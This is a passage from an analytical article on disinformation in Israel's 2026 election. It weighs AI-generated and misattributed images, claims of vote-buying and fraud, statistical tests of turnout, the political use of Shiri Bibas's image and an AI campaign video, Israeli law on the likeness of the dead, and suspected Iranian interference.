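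Reuters reported that day that national turnout was 55.7% after nine hours of voting, but this figure can't be used to test either man's claim because it does not distinguish between communities. Arab turnout had plenty of room to rise, since a little over half of eligible Arab citizens voted in 2022, compared with about 71% of all eligible voters.

The final result also points to a large increase. The two Arab lists' 19 seats correspond to something like 15% of the national vote, depending on how many votes went to parties below the threshold. In 2022 the three main Arab lists took a little under 11% between them, and that includes the votes of the one that failed to enter the Knesset. Some of the growth may have come from Arab voters who had previously chosen other parties, or from Jewish voters. But those shifts would have to be very big to explain all of it, so most of it probably came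 from turnout. The gap that Tibi described in the afternoon may also have narrowed by the time the polls closed. (Some of Netanyahu's supporters later treated the high turnout as a sign of fraud, which is a different claim.)

His statement that turnout on the right was low is harder to check. The ballot is secret, so officials know how many people have voted at each polling station but not which party they chose. Analysts can make a rough estimate from turnout in towns that usually vote for the right. Likud's first place in the final count doesn't disprove the statement, because its supporters could have waited until the evening to vote, perhaps after appeals like Netanyahu's.

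Even a genuine photograph of a crowd in Sakhnin would have been poor evidence of turnout, which is the share of eligible voters who have voted. A queue shows only how many people are waiting at one place at one moment. It can be long because many people want to vote, because the polling committee is slow, or because everyone has come after work.

### The same warning in 2015 and 2019

Netanyahu had given this warning on election day in March 2015, when he said in a Facebook video that right-wing rule was in danger, that Arab voters were heading to the polls in droves, and that left-wing organisations were bringing them in buses. Arab turnout rose that year but remained below the national rate. Netanyahu won and later apologised to Arab citizens for the remark. Israelis still remember it well enough that Kahan could head his passage on the Sakhnin picture "The Arabs are streaming", the AI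 version. Netanyahu's use of Tibi's bus photograph in 2026 also recalled his 2015 claim about buses.

In September 2019 he told supporters at Jerusalem's central bus station that turnout was high among Arabs and low on the right. This time a mislabelled photograph accompanied the message. The New Arab's *Netanyahu supporters warn of Palestinian voters using photo from Turkish elections* (2019) reported that an anonymous Hebrew-language account on Twitter (now X) had posted a photograph of people queuing to vote and presented them as Arab citizens of Israel. Yair Netanyahu, the prime minister's son, retweeted it. Tibi pointed out that the photograph came from Turkey. Turkish users identified it as a scene from Turkey's June 2018 election, and the signs in the background were in Turkish.

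The 2019 photograph was easy to expose because it showed a real scene, with a place, a date and readable signs. Once people identified these, the dispute ended. Whoever posted it had to find an existing photograph that looked about right, and missed the details that were wrong. With an image generator, anyone can ask for a crowd of the right size, with clothes and surroundings that fit the story, and the result has no Turkish signs and no earlier copy to find. Debunking it usually means asking the public to trust an expert's judgement, which is hard for people who already suspect the experts of siding with the opposition.

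AI also makes it easier to doubt real pictures. Sharon Haleva-Amir, a communications scholar at Reichman University, told Kennedy that people who can't tell what is real from what is generated end up believing nothing. Middle East Monitor, for example, ran a genuine election-day photograph of Arab citizens voting at a polling station in Nazareth, by Adri Salido, above its story about the fake. After a few cases like Sakhnin, people who dislike such a photograph can dismiss it as AI.

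The jump in reach between the two elections probably had little to do with the technology. When Tibi took his screenshot in 2019, the tweet had two retweets and 11 likes. Those counts don't measure views and may have grown before the tweet disappeared, but its reach was clearly tiny compared with two million views. The original came from an obscure account with some help from the prime minister's son, while in 2026 the prime minister posted the picture himself.

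The person behind the 2019 account admitted that the description had been inaccurate, and the tweet was deleted. By contrast, Netanyahu, Likud and Channel 14 do not appear to have publicly corrected or defended the Sakhnin picture, or explained where it came from, and there is no report that Netanyahu took the post down. In November he was still alleging that the election's integrity had been violated, according to Palestine News Network's *نتنياهو يواصل حملة التشكيك بالانتخابات ونزع الشرعية عن التصويت العربي* (2026).

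## Were ballots damaged, bought or forged, as posts claimed?

As far as anyone has established, ballots were mostly not damaged, bought or forged. The Central Elections Committee found no systematic damage to ballot slips, FakeReporter said the story about a truck full of cash was invented, and nobody has produced evidence of bribery or forgery big enough to change the result. But police did seize envelopes of money in the Negev hours before the polls opened, and Likud says the authorities have ignored more than a thousand complaints about Arab polling stations.

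None of these stories seems to have needed AI. The truck and turnout stories could spread as plain text, the story about Sheikh Tarif distorted a real message, and the Rahat video is ordinary phone footage. The report about damaged slips came with a picture of a crumpled slip, which Kahan did not describe as AI-made. Of the domestic examples in Kahan's account, only the picture of the Sakhnin crowd was made with an image generator.

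### Damaged slips and a false endorsement

Netanyahu's post about damaged slips advised voters to check that their slip was in good condition, which is sensible in any election. But the post also made the misleading claim that somebody was damaging the slips of right-wing parties in particular. One crumpled slip doesn't show who crumpled it, whether they meant to, or how many others were damaged.

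The Central Elections Committee based its denial on a thorough check and said it was dealing with isolated incidents immediately. So it accepted that some slips were damaged, which is unsurprising when millions of people vote on paper.

Someone could deliberately mark the top few slips in a rival party's pile, hoping that the next voters wouldn't notice and that officials would disqualify their votes at the count. But changing an election result this way would take a lot of people. A Knesset seat takes about 40,000 votes. If each saboteur spoiled five votes, it would take 8,000 saboteurs to deprive Likud of one seat, and all the affected voters would have to miss the damage.

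Sabotage on that scale would also be visible in the results, because officials record the number of invalid votes at each polling station. In 2022 about 30,000 of 4.8 million votes were invalid for any reason, less than one seat's worth. If somebody had spoiled large numbers of Likud slips in 2026, places where Likud normally does well should have unusually many invalid votes. Likud doesn't seem to have named any such places, and it won more seats than most polls had predicted.

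An X account called Melukadim News revived a story that Sheikh Tarif had endorsed Likud. The story did not allege fraud. Israel's Druze votes are worth perhaps a seat or two in all and are split among several parties, so even a successful fake endorsement could have moved only part of a seat. Kahan gave no view count for the story, and fact-checkers could check it fairly easily because Tarif's original thank-you message was public.

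### The truck and the envelopes

The Telegram channel Israel News Without Censorship published the story about Ra'am's truckload of cash. The story had no known basis, but it resembles a real event.

Overnight before the vote, police searched homes in Segev Shalom and Ar'ara, two Bedouin communities in the Negev, and arrested three men. Tamari (2026), in *3 arrested in Negev election bribery probe as police seize cash*, reported that officers had found envelopes holding tens of thousands of shekels, which they believed were for people who would vote for Ra'am. They also found ballot slips. Ra'am replied that its activists had done nothing improper and accused "Ben-Gvir's police force" of trying to suppress the Arab vote, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Police arrest three on suspicion of attempting election bribery*. (The police answer to Ben-Gvir's ministry.)

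Two days after the vote, police arrested four more people, three of them school principals. ynetnews' *Four more arrested in election bribery probe as Likud seeks revotes* (2026) quoted an unnamed Bedouin source who said activists visit poor families a day or two before the election, give them 200 or 300 shekels as "assistance", and ask them to support a party. The source said drivers who take people to the polls get fuel vouchers worth 100 shekels. The source didn't understand the outcry, and said Arab parties had learned the method from Shas, an ultra-Orthodox party in Netanyahu's bloc. This is one anonymous person's account, but it makes small-scale vote-buying sound plausible, and not limited to Arab parties.

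The sums in the posts are much less plausible. If the "tens of thousands" of shekels police found means at most 100,000, eight million is at least 80 times that amount. The seized money would have paid for at most 500 gifts of 200 shekels, while Ra'am's eight seats represent roughly 300,000 votes. There may have been more money that police didn't find.

Likud exaggerated too. Its 28 October statement cited "thousands" of envelopes containing cash and Ra'am slips (Azulay, 2026, *Netanyahu's Likud accuses Arab parties of election fraud, demands police probe*). If it meant the envelopes police had seized, and there were 2,000 of them, each would have held less than 50 shekels, far below the going rate the Bedouin source described. Likud could have meant other envelopes, but the only seizure police had announced by then seems to be the one in the Negev.

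The criminal case soon weakened. Curiel (2026), in *בוטל מעצר הבית של חשוד נוסף בפרשת שוחד הבחירות*, reported that a court in Beersheba freed one suspect, a doctor, without conditions on 1 November, although the police had asked for seven days of house arrest. The next day a judge lifted the conditions on another suspect. By then nearly all the suspects were out of custody. A 63-year-old man was still awaiting a hearing on a third extension of his detention. The court considered his situation different from the others', though police had searched his home without a warrant.

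Courts often release suspects before trial, so these decisions don't clear anyone. But a court that believed the suspects were part of an organised attempt to buy an election would probably have imposed some conditions on their release.

In November, suspicion also fell on the arrests themselves. According to i24NEWS's *Israel election probe finds no evidence of fraud sufficient to change results* (2026), police had allegedly arrested the Ra'am activists on the basis of false information from Netanyahu's office. The attorney general's office was consulting Lahav 433, the police serious-crime unit that had also been handling the bribery case, about whether to open an investigation. The allegation is so far unproven, but if it is true, the prime minister's office would have helped produce the best-documented evidence for the "stolen election".

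On 17 November Sohlberg announced that a Shin Bet investigation had found no evidence of bribes "on a scale that could affect the election results". This does not rule out smaller payments, but it is hard to reconcile with a truckload of cash.

### One video from Rahat, three stories

The same accusation spread through a short video from Rahat, which Zommer followed through three presentations in the week after the vote. The video shows some young men sitting beside a white plastic table in the yard of the al-Hikma school, with a sheikh in a white robe standing behind them. It shows no money.

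Channel 14 showed it first, on 29 October, in an item by its reporter Moti Castel. A witness whom the channel described as a polling station observer said an armed man had offered him and a companion 400 shekels each to vote for Ra'am. Amit Halevi, a Likud lawmaker, said in the studio that he had gone to the school that evening and met people who had received such offers.

On 1 November the right-wing organisation Ad Kan published the same footage as the first in a series of "testimonies". In this version, the witness was now a member of the polling-station committee. He and another man had faced a "lynch", two Jews against 50 Bedouin, and the armed man was one of the 50. The bribe was now a fuel card worth 400 shekels for each of them, in return for voting for the Joint List and sending a photograph to prove it.

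The third presentation was a Channel 14 programme on YouTube with a title about an offer of 600 shekels to vote for "Ra'am or the Joint List".

Somebody may still have offered a bribe despite these differences. In both of the first two versions, two men were offered 400 shekels a head, and a frightened witness can easily get details wrong. But somebody who offers money for a vote has to say which party to vote for, so the witness ought to remember it. It is also strange that the first version, as Zommer described it, didn't include a mob of 50. Viewers couldn't settle any of this from the video, which shows so little that it fits all three stories equally well.

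AI would have added little here. A real video of a real school is easy to authenticate, and people who see that the footage is genuine may assume that the story is true. The tools described earlier for detecting AI-generated pictures would not have flagged the video.

Zommer's article also reported that on 29 October, two days after the vote, FakeReporter counted 9,069 anti-Arab mentions on X, more than six a minute and 428% above the level on election day. That implies about 1,700 mentions on election day.

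The steep rise can't be attributed to the video, because other events could also have caused it. Likud had declared the election stolen the evening before. On the 29th the count ended, police made their four new arrests, and Sohlberg's request for an investigation into foreign money became public. A mention can also be hostile without containing a false claim, and one user can post dozens of them. The figure is good evidence that hostility towards Arabs grew after the polls closed, when the posts in FakeReporter's report were already a day or two old.

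### When is turnout too high to be real?

The turnout claim is harder to assess than the others because an impossible turnout at a polling station would be evidence of fraud. Yair Netanyahu and others posted about "illogical" turnout figures as evidence of fraud, and FakeReporter called their claims unfounded.

The claim is weak for Arab citizens as a whole. Their turnout may have come close to the national rate, but about 75% of them voted in 1999, so they have voted at a similar rate before. They also had a motive to vote, since the prime minister was telling the country that their votes endangered it.

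The Central Elections Committee publishes results for each polling station, including how many people were registered and how many voted, and in any election some stations' figures look odd. After the April 2019 election, for example, Likud drew attention to a station in an Arab community that had reported 97% turnout and round vote totals (Allon, 2019, *Central Election Committee head seeks probe into suspected voter fraud*).

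Turnout varies between polling stations by chance alone. If a station has 600 registered voters, each with a 70% chance of voting, 420 will vote on average, but the actual number will typically differ from that by about 11 people, or a little under two percentage points. About 95% of such stations will have a turnout between 66% and 74%. Israel has roughly 12,000 polling stations, so even if they all had identical voters, close to 300 would come out above that range by chance.

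Real polling stations differ much more than this, because people don't decide independently. Relatives and neighbours often vote or stay at home together, and a street of pensioners votes differently from a street of students. It is therefore not unusual for a station with 80% turnout to be beside one with 65%. Turnout of 97% does need an explanation, because it means only 18 of the 600 people on the register didn't vote, and those 18 have to include everyone who was ill or living abroad.

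The round totals are weaker evidence. Any one party's total has about a one in ten chance of ending in zero, so three totals at the same station will all end in zero about once in a thousand times. With 12,000 stations, that should happen by chance about a dozen times in every election. It is reasonable to investigate a station with both peculiarities, and in 2019 the committee's chairman asked for an investigation.

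Turnout is more informative when shown with how people voted. The figures below are invented and describe four polling stations in one school, each with 600 registered voters.

| Station | Voted | Party X | Party Y | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 402 (67%) | 201 (50%) | 161 (40%) | 40 (10%) |
| B | 438 (73%) | 219 (50%) | 175 (40%) | 44 (10%) |
| C | 540 (90%) | 270 (50%) | 216 (40%) | 54 (10%) |
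| D | 582 (97%) | 372 (64%) | 168 (29%) | 42 (7%) |

Chance can explain the gap between A and B. Station C's turnout is too high to be chance, but its voters chose the same parties in the same proportions as their neighbours, as they might if one large clan had decided that everybody should vote. Station D shows what ballot stuffing often looks like. I made it by adding 162 false votes for Party X to an honest station with 420 voters, which raised both the turnout and that party's share.

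The test can flag an honest result and miss a fraudulent one. D's result could be honest if Party X had sent minibuses for its own supporters. C's could be fraudulent if members of the polling-station committee had waited until the evening and shared out the unused votes among their parties. Sagi Keizler, Likud's director of election integrity, has alleged that people at Arab polling stations distribute votes this way at the end of the day.

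To go further, investigators can compare the number of envelopes in the box with the number of names the committee crossed off. Likud's statement of 28 October alleged mismatches between the two but did not give the figures needed to judge them. A difference of one or two is probably a counting mistake, but 162 is too many to explain that way. If dishonest officials crossed off extra names to make the numbers match, investigators can check whether anyone crossed off was abroad or dead on election day.

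There seems to be no published analysis of this kind for 2026. *Netanyahu alleges 'rampant' Arab voter fraud scandal, but his claim is unfounded* (Magid, 2019) gives a partial one for April 2019. It reports that The Times of Israel had obtained records from more than 100 polling stations with irregular turnout compared with neighboring stations. Fewer than a third were in Arab towns. Others were in the ultra-Orthodox settlements of Modiin Illit and Beitar Illit and in cities such as Netanya and Petah Tikva.

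This is good evidence that strange turnout isn't peculiar to Arab towns, but they may still have had more than their share of it. Arab citizens are about a fifth of the population, so any share between a fifth and a third would be disproportionately high. Irregular turnout can also mean unusually low turnout, which nobody was complaining about.

The people who posted about "illogical" turnout had noticed a possible sign of fraud, but they skipped all the steps that would distinguish fraud from enthusiasm. Some stations may yet turn out to have false votes, but generally high turnout across Arab towns is not evidence of that.

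### The stolen-election claim before the vote

Likud had been making versions of this accusation for years. In April 2019 it sent about 1,200 people with hidden cameras to Arab polling stations, and the organisers later boasted that they had caused the record low turnout there. Netanyahu then said that fraud had lifted Ra'am-Balad, an alliance of two Arab parties, over the electoral threshold and cost him a majority. Ra'am-Balad had cleared the threshold by only a few hundred votes, so a small amount of fraud could have been enough to lift it over.

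Police found minimal tampering, and some of it helped Netanyahu's side. Magid reported evidence of false votes for Likud in the Druze town of Kisra-Sumei, and said police in Tamra planned to charge a Shas representative suspected of adding seven slips. The Central Elections Committee banned Likud activists from using cameras at the next election, according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu claims his Knesset majority was stolen from him*. The committee planned instead to send 3,000 of its own independent observers, with body cameras for cases where there was real reason to suspect fraud.

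On the night of the 2022 election, which Netanyahu's bloc won, Likud warned of a "large-scale attempt to violently falsify the election results" in Arab communities. The Jerusalem Post reported at the time that police and the committee rejected the claim.

The Seventh Eye, a watchdog, began preparing for a repeat in June 2026. Its staff had monitored hundreds of hours of television news and political speeches with Subtext, a system that combines AI with human analysis. In *The False Narratives Playbook* (2026), they listed the false stories they expected before the election, hoping that people would resist a lie better if they had already seen it explained. The first entry, on Arab citizens and parties, included the claim that high Arab turnout would lead to the end of the Jewish state. Four months later, Netanyahu's emergency appeal on election day combined the same two ideas.

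The playbook also discussed a future story about a "rigged or stolen election". It said news reports warning of fraud claims might not help much, because such warnings can mix manipulation with real concerns.

Persico (2026), in *Hundreds of Instances of False Election Propaganda Narratives on TV Channels*, found that Channel 14 accounted for more than half of the cases in June and July, though channels not aligned with Netanyahu also contributed. At the end of August, Kadron (2026), in *קמפיין גניבת הבחירות מתחמם על הקווים ועשוי להתפרץ מיד אחרי סגירת הקלפיות*, warned that the stolen-election campaign could break out as soon as the polls closed and called for a plan to cover the next 72 hours. By 13 October, the stolen-election story was prominent enough in Likud's campaign material for two television journalists, Noga Nir-Neeman and Gil Tamary, to rebut it on air.

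On election day, Tausig described how Channel 14 had laid the groundwork by accusing Netanyahu's rivals and undermining trust in the Central Elections Committee and its chairman. The outbreak Kadron had predicted came within a day of the polls closing, when Likud wrote on X that Arab parties "that support terrorism" had stolen the election through bribery, threats, violence and forgery. A week after the vote, Tausig reported that programmes on Channels 12 and 13 and the public broadcaster were helping to promote the campaign against the Arab parties, and that the media were promoting the stolen-election story along with it.

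The Seventh Eye is not neutral. It routinely calls Netanyahu "the accused prime minister", because he is on trial for corruption, and its counts depend on what its own staff classify as false. Its forecast is more persuasive than its counts because it published the forecast months before anyone knew the result, though the forecast was not difficult to make after 2019 and 2022.

It is also unclear from the record how much anyone planned. Likud and Channel 14 may have worked from a common strategy, or they may have repeated a familiar complaint that their audience liked. Either way, viewers who had heard for months that Arabs and election officials might steal the vote needed no more evidence on election day than a crumpled slip.

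### What Likud's witnesses reported, and what anyone has confirmed

Likud's case rests mainly on reports from its own people at Arab polling stations. Castel reported on Channel 14 that a joint operation by Likud and Religious Zionism had sent about 2,000 observers there. On election day Likud reported 620 unusual incidents and then submitted 775 complaints to the Central Elections Committee, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Likud submits 775 complaints to CEC regarding alleged fraud*. Three weeks later the number of complaints was 1,281.

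Likud's people reported several voters entering the booth together, individuals voting under more than one identity, and threats and violence against polling officials. Some of these would produce false votes, while others, such as threats against a Likud representative, are serious offences that may not affect the count. The police drew this distinction in 2019, when an official told Magid that Likud's material contained significant proof of threats against its representatives but that these did not amount to voter fraud.

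A party that sends 2,000 people to look for irregularities in Arab towns will receive complaints from those towns, so the total doesn't show whether voting there was worse than elsewhere. A fair comparison would need observers looking just as hard for irregularities in places like Netanya and Modiin Illit.

Keizler put the party's case in The Jerusalem Post's *Likud official alleges thousands of claims of election fraud uninvestigated*. He insisted that his witnesses were committee members, whom the state pays to run the polling station, not observers. Zommer found that Ad Kan had presented party observers as committee members. Keizler may still be right about his own witnesses, since parties appoint people to both roles, but either way they represent the party that chose them.

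More generally, he argued that nobody at a polling station in an Arab town has much reason to report a neighbour, because the secretary, the police officer and the guard may all be Arabs, and most of them local. That is a fair concern about any close-knit community, including the ultra-Orthodox ones that support Netanyahu's bloc, and it is why rival parties sit on the committee.

Keizler's strongest criticism was that nobody had spoken to any of the 1,281 complainants. If so, the authorities could not know that all the complaints were false. In 2019 a newspaper column made a similar allegation, that police had questioned only two of 82 election officials who had reported irregularities. On the day Keizler spoke, the Central Elections Committee said that it would pass further complaints to investigators over the coming week, and that to the best of its knowledge these did not affect the result.

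Keizler said in the same interview, "We're not saying the elections were stolen from us; we're saying investigate." But his party had posted on X the day after the vote that the elections were stolen.

Keizler had spoken of serious irregularities at every polling station in the Arab sector, but eight days later Likud challenged the results in court at only 120 of them, in 41 Arab communities, according to *הליכוד הגישה ערעור רשמי על תוצאות הבחירות ב-120 קלפיות* (Ettinger, 2026). Its main ground was unlawful tracking of voters. Parties like to know who has voted so they can telephone those who haven't, but Supreme Court rulings forbid sending that information out of the polling station. Likud also alleged violations of ballot secrecy at 53 of the stations.

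Secrecy protects voters from relatives or employers who want to see how they vote, and it makes bribes much less useful because a party cannot check how the people it bribed voted. But a vote is still genuine if a phone call prompted the voter to go to the polls. Even if Likud proves all of its tracking claims, it will not have shown that anyone forged a ballot. Ettinger expected no material effect on the results, and Eisenkot's party, Yashar, accused Likud of refusing to accept the voters' decision, as The Jerusalem Post's *Likud appeals election results, seeks reruns at 120 polling stations* also reported.

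Otzma Yehudit and a group called the Choosing Life Forum asked the Jerusalem District Court to annul the whole election, citing more than 700 reports of suspected fraud and foreign interference, according to Israel National News' *Otzma Yehudit asks court to invalidate elections* (2026).

Far fewer irregularities have been confirmed than the posts claimed. The Central Elections Committee acknowledged isolated problems with ballot slips. Police have the envelopes from the Negev, but no court has found that anyone used them to buy votes. No ruling has been reported on either legal challenge.

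## How was the image of Shiri Bibas used?

Kahan listed the use of Shiri Bibas's image among the main findings of FakeReporter's report, but it is unclear what the material showed, who posted it, which party or message it served, or whether anyone used AI to make it.

The Hebrew word Kahan used for "image", *dmut*, can mean a person's likeness, figure or character. It could describe an AI-made video of Bibas speaking, a genuine photograph beside an invented quotation, or a fake account with her face as its profile picture. Only the video would be a deepfake, so it is safer not to use that term for the material.

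The image of Shiri Bibas probably had fewer than a million views. FakeReporter's total also includes the views of Netanyahu's two posts, and the remainder covers the cash truck, the Tarif story and anything else it counted, as well as the image.

There is no known response from her relatives, a party or a platform, and it is unclear whether the material is still online. Her relatives may never have seen it, or they may have decided that a public complaint would only show it to more people.

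### Why her image matters to Israelis

On 7 October 2023, gunmen from Gaza took Shiri Bibas and her sons, four-year-old Ariel and nine-month-old Kfir, from Kibbutz Nir Oz. They took her husband, Yarden, separately. Kfir was the youngest of the hostages. A video from that morning shows her holding both boys in a blanket with armed men around her, and it became one of the best-known scenes of the attack.

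Hamas later said that Israeli bombing had killed all three. The family chose not to believe it. In a statement published by Israel National News, a relative, Yifat, asked the public not to forget them. Israel later concluded from forensic tests that their captors had murdered them. Hamas denies this.

On 20 February 2025, Hamas handed over the boys' bodies and another that it said was Shiri's. Israeli tests showed that the third body was somebody else's. The Media Line's *Bibas Sister Slams Netanyahu, Demands Respect for Family’s Tragedy* reports that Shiri's body was returned about two days later, after protests. Yarden, who had come home alive on 1 February, buried his wife and sons on 26 February.

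For sixteen months, Israelis knew the faces of Shiri Bibas and her two sons without knowing whether they were alive. Strangers wore orange in reference to the boys' red hair. When the bodies were returned, the family thanked the public for its "warm embrace" in a statement quoted in The Algemeiner's *Bibas Family Thanks Israel for ‘Warm Embrace’ in ‘Moment of Crisis’* (2025). Israelis were arguing bitterly about how to get the hostages back, but a mother with two small children belonged to neither side. Her image is therefore valuable in a campaign, because voters who distrust every politician may still stop to look at it.

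Others had used her image long before the election. Hamas displayed pictures of the dead hostages beneath a picture of Netanyahu as a vampire on the stage where it handed over their coffins. Firstpost's *‘Shut up’: Israeli PM Netanyahu faces Bibas family ire* (2025) reports that a few days later Netanyahu held up the family's picture during a speech and described the killings in gruesome detail.

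The Bibas family's lawyer sent a letter demanding that Netanyahu and other officials stop publishing information about the deaths, according to Middle East Eye's *Bibas family demands Israeli government stops using captives' deaths in public*. Ofri Bibas Levy, Yarden's sister, also accused news outlets, social media users and Israel's public diplomats of exploiting the family's pain for political gain. She accepted that Israel had a case to make abroad, but wanted it made sensitively and "in coordination with the family", as The Media Line quoted her.

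The letter was about details of the deaths, so it did not cover every use of Shiri's picture. But the wish behind it was public and clear, and anyone who put her image into an election campaign twenty months later without asking the family was ignoring that wish.

### The young man in Likud's video

Everyone could see what the Likud video of July 2026 showed, but people argued about whether a dead man was in it.

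Gal Eisenkot died in December 2023 in a tunnel explosion in Gaza, while serving as a reservist in a commando unit. Thousands of people, including Netanyahu, went to his funeral, according to i24NEWS's *Netanyahu accused of mocking Eisenkot's slain son in AI-generated campaign ad*. Netanyahu and Likud published the video on the night of 20 July. In it, an AI-generated version of Gal's father runs with open arms towards a young man, whom the video does not name, and swerves to Abbas at the last moment.

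Many viewers saw a father running to his dead son. Einav Zangauker, whose own son spent 738 days as a hostage of Hamas, wrote that she had at first imagined Gal running towards his father, and that such a hug "would have warmed the heart". Limor Livnat, a former Likud minister, wrote that Arthur Finkelstein, the American strategist who helped Netanyahu win his first election in 1996, would never have approved a video like this about a rival whose son had been killed in a war that Netanyahu had managed and failed in. Both reactions appear in Fox (2026), *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot’s fallen son*. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post called the incident "cruel and reckless".

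Netanyahu's team denied any connection with Gal. Likud then released a second version that replaced the young man with a woman, and Netanyahu's adviser Jonatan Urich shared it with the words "For the avoidance of doubt". Netanyahu wrote that extremists online were creating "false conspiracy theories" to conceal the simple truth that Eisenkot could not form a government without the Arab parties and Yair Golan.

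The second version supports Likud's account a little, because it conveyed the message about Abbas just as well with a woman, so Likud didn't need Gal's likeness. An image generator asked for a young Israeli man could also produce a passing resemblance to Gal by chance. But a campaign that had deliberately used his photograph could have made the same swap after people complained. The instructions and any pictures that Likud's staff gave the generator would probably show whether they used his photograph, but Likud doesn't seem to have published them.

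Livnat objected to making this kind of video about a bereaved father at all, so her criticism doesn't depend on whether the resemblance was deliberate. Presumably somebody at Likud watched the clip before it went out, and Gal's death was national news. Even if the resemblance was an accident, the campaign was careless about what a father with open arms would bring to mind.

Eisenkot told Channel 13 that he had felt "deep contempt for Netanyahu and his entourage" after watching it, according to The Straits Times. His party answered the political point separately, with a montage of Likud politicians praising Abbas over the years. They included Amichai Chikli, now a minister, who had been "very impressed" by Abbas's moderate line. The montage ended with the claim that Netanyahu had no government without the non-Zionist parties.

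Other bereaved people who entered politics became targets. Laly Derai, whose son died fighting in Gaza in 2024, ran for the far-right party Amcha Israel and said that a smear campaign had accused her of betraying his memory. A week before the vote, an unofficial Facebook page for Likud supporters contrasted Zangauker, who looked frenzied and was surrounded by red-tinted protesters, with Talik Gvili, a Likud candidate and also a hostage's mother, who looked calm in front of an Israeli flag. The caption was "It is us or them". Unlike Bibas, Derai and Zangauker could answer these attacks. Derai told AFP that the campaign against her had strengthened her decision to enter politics.

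### What is wrong with it, if nobody is fooled?

Few people could have believed the scene in the Likud video was real, and a fact-checker would have found little to correct, but people were still outraged. So the harm in using a dead person's image is at least partly separate from deception, and the usual remedies for false posts don't fully address it.

The most obvious difference is that Sheikh Tarif is alive and can deny that he endorsed Likud, while Shiri Bibas is dead and could not agree or object if somebody faked her endorsement of a party. Her relatives could point out that she had never said it, but they couldn't know how she would have voted in 2026, and they might not agree with each other.

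The image may also promote something Shiri's living relatives reject. In February 2025, while the family was still waiting for Shiri's body, Ofri Bibas Levy said they were not looking for revenge and only wanted Shiri back (Ghermezian, *Aunt of Kfir and Ariel Bibas Says Family Not Seeking Revenge*). Someone could very easily put Shiri's face beside a demand for revenge, and many people who shared the image would think they were honouring her.

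Grief probably makes such a post harder to challenge too. Someone who says that a picture of a murdered mother is fake can sound as if they are doubting the murder, or quibbling while others mourn. Users who would mock a bad picture of a queue may therefore not challenge this one. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it on the election-day material.

An AI label wouldn't help much on a video of Shiri Bibas either, because everybody knows she isn't campaigning. It would make clear that the words were invented, but her family would still have to watch her say them. A label would have been more useful on the Sakhnin picture, where voters mainly needed to know that the crowd was not real.

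There is a reasonable case for some political use of the dead, because the deaths of 7 October and of the hostages are public events and voters are entitled to judge a government by them. A rule against any such use would mainly protect the politicians who were in charge when these people died. Gil Dickmann answered the Likud video by posting a photograph of his cousin Carmel Gat with other hostages whom Hamas had killed alongside her in a tunnel. His post was plainly political, but few people would call it exploitation.

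Relatives sometimes want to use AI too. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, had his voice recreated to lobby Congress for gun control. Their permission is not the same as his, but they knew him and had to live with the result.

It therefore makes sense to treat real pictures and invented scenes differently. A real photograph with an accurate caption belongs in an argument about how someone died, though using it without asking is often unkind. Invented words or actions add nothing true to that argument, so the case for publishing them against the family's wishes is much weaker. By this standard, Netanyahu's 2025 speech was insensitive, and a fabricated endorsement from Shiri Bibas would be worse. It is unclear what the election-day material showed, and therefore which category it belongs to.

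### What Israeli law protects

Israeli law gives a dead person's likeness only patchy protection. No single statute seems to give relatives general control over it, and the closest laws deal with other problems.

The Defamation Law of 1965 treats defamation of a dead person like defamation of a living one, except that nobody can bring a civil suit over it. Prosecutors can file charges only if a close relative asks them to, and they have to prove that the publisher intended to cause harm. The content must also be defamatory, which broadly means that it would humiliate the person or expose them to hatred or contempt. A post that showed Shiri Bibas as a heroine and had her recommend a party might not meet that test.

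The Protection of Privacy Law of 1981 restricts humiliating photographs and the use of somebody's name, picture or voice for profit. It mostly covers what happens to people while they are alive. It does restrict publishing identifiable photographs of a dead body, but that wouldn't cover an ordinary portrait or an AI-made video of a woman who appears to be alive. Israeli courts have also recognised a right to control the commercial use of one's own image. Heirs might be able to inherit this right, but it fits advertisements much better than political posts.

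Relatives could appeal to the broader principle of human dignity. In 1992 the Supreme Court sided with a widower, Lionel Kestenbaum, after a Jerusalem burial society refused to let him put Latin letters on his wife's gravestone. The court treated respect for the dead and their families as part of human dignity. The ruling supports the idea that a family has a say in how others remember its dead, but it offers much less support for an order against an anonymous account.

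During a campaign, a petition to the Central Elections Committee is much faster than a lawsuit. Israel National News reported that when Bennett complained about a doctored image, Sohlberg ordered Likud to remove it from all its accounts immediately and pay 8,500 shekels in costs. But Bennett was alive and a candidate, and he knew whom to complain about. If an anonymous account posted the Bibas material, Shiri Bibas's relatives would first have to find out who ran the account or persuade the platform to act.

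The proposals for reform don't clearly fill the gap. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda* called for urgent steps to prohibit fabricated images aimed at political opponents, but Shiri Bibas was not a political opponent. In a dispute that Einhorn covered in September, Sohlberg also had to decide during the campaign how far the politician Benny Gantz could go in using AI-made children, but those children were not real people.

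The family's most practical option might be a copyright claim. Whoever takes a photograph usually owns the rights to it, and platforms tend to act quickly when an owner complains. A claim could work against someone who copied a family snapshot, but it would be much less useful against a face that an image generator redrew or footage of the kidnapping that the attackers filmed.

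## How strong is the evidence of Iranian interference?

The public evidence that Iran interfered online on election day is weak. FakeReporter linked something it found to Iran, but it is unclear what that was or how it made the link. The evidence that Iran has run fake Israeli accounts for years is much stronger, which makes the election-day finding plausible but doesn't prove it.

### What FakeReporter found on election day

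Kahan described the finding as a "suspicion of Iranian interference" and as "network infrastructure linked to Iran". It is unclear which accounts or websites this covered, what they posted, how many people saw it, or what tied them to Iran. The word "network" is also ambiguous because the Hebrew *reshet* can mean the internet, so the infrastructure could have been servers and web addresses, or just a group of accounts that worked together.

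If researchers suspect Iran, they have some reason to think it was involved but haven't ruled out other explanations. If they link a network to Iran, they have found a particular connection, such as a server that an earlier Iranian campaign also used, but a hired contractor or a sympathiser abroad could account for it. Neither of Kahan's phrases means that Iranians ran the network, and even if they did, they might not have worked for the state.

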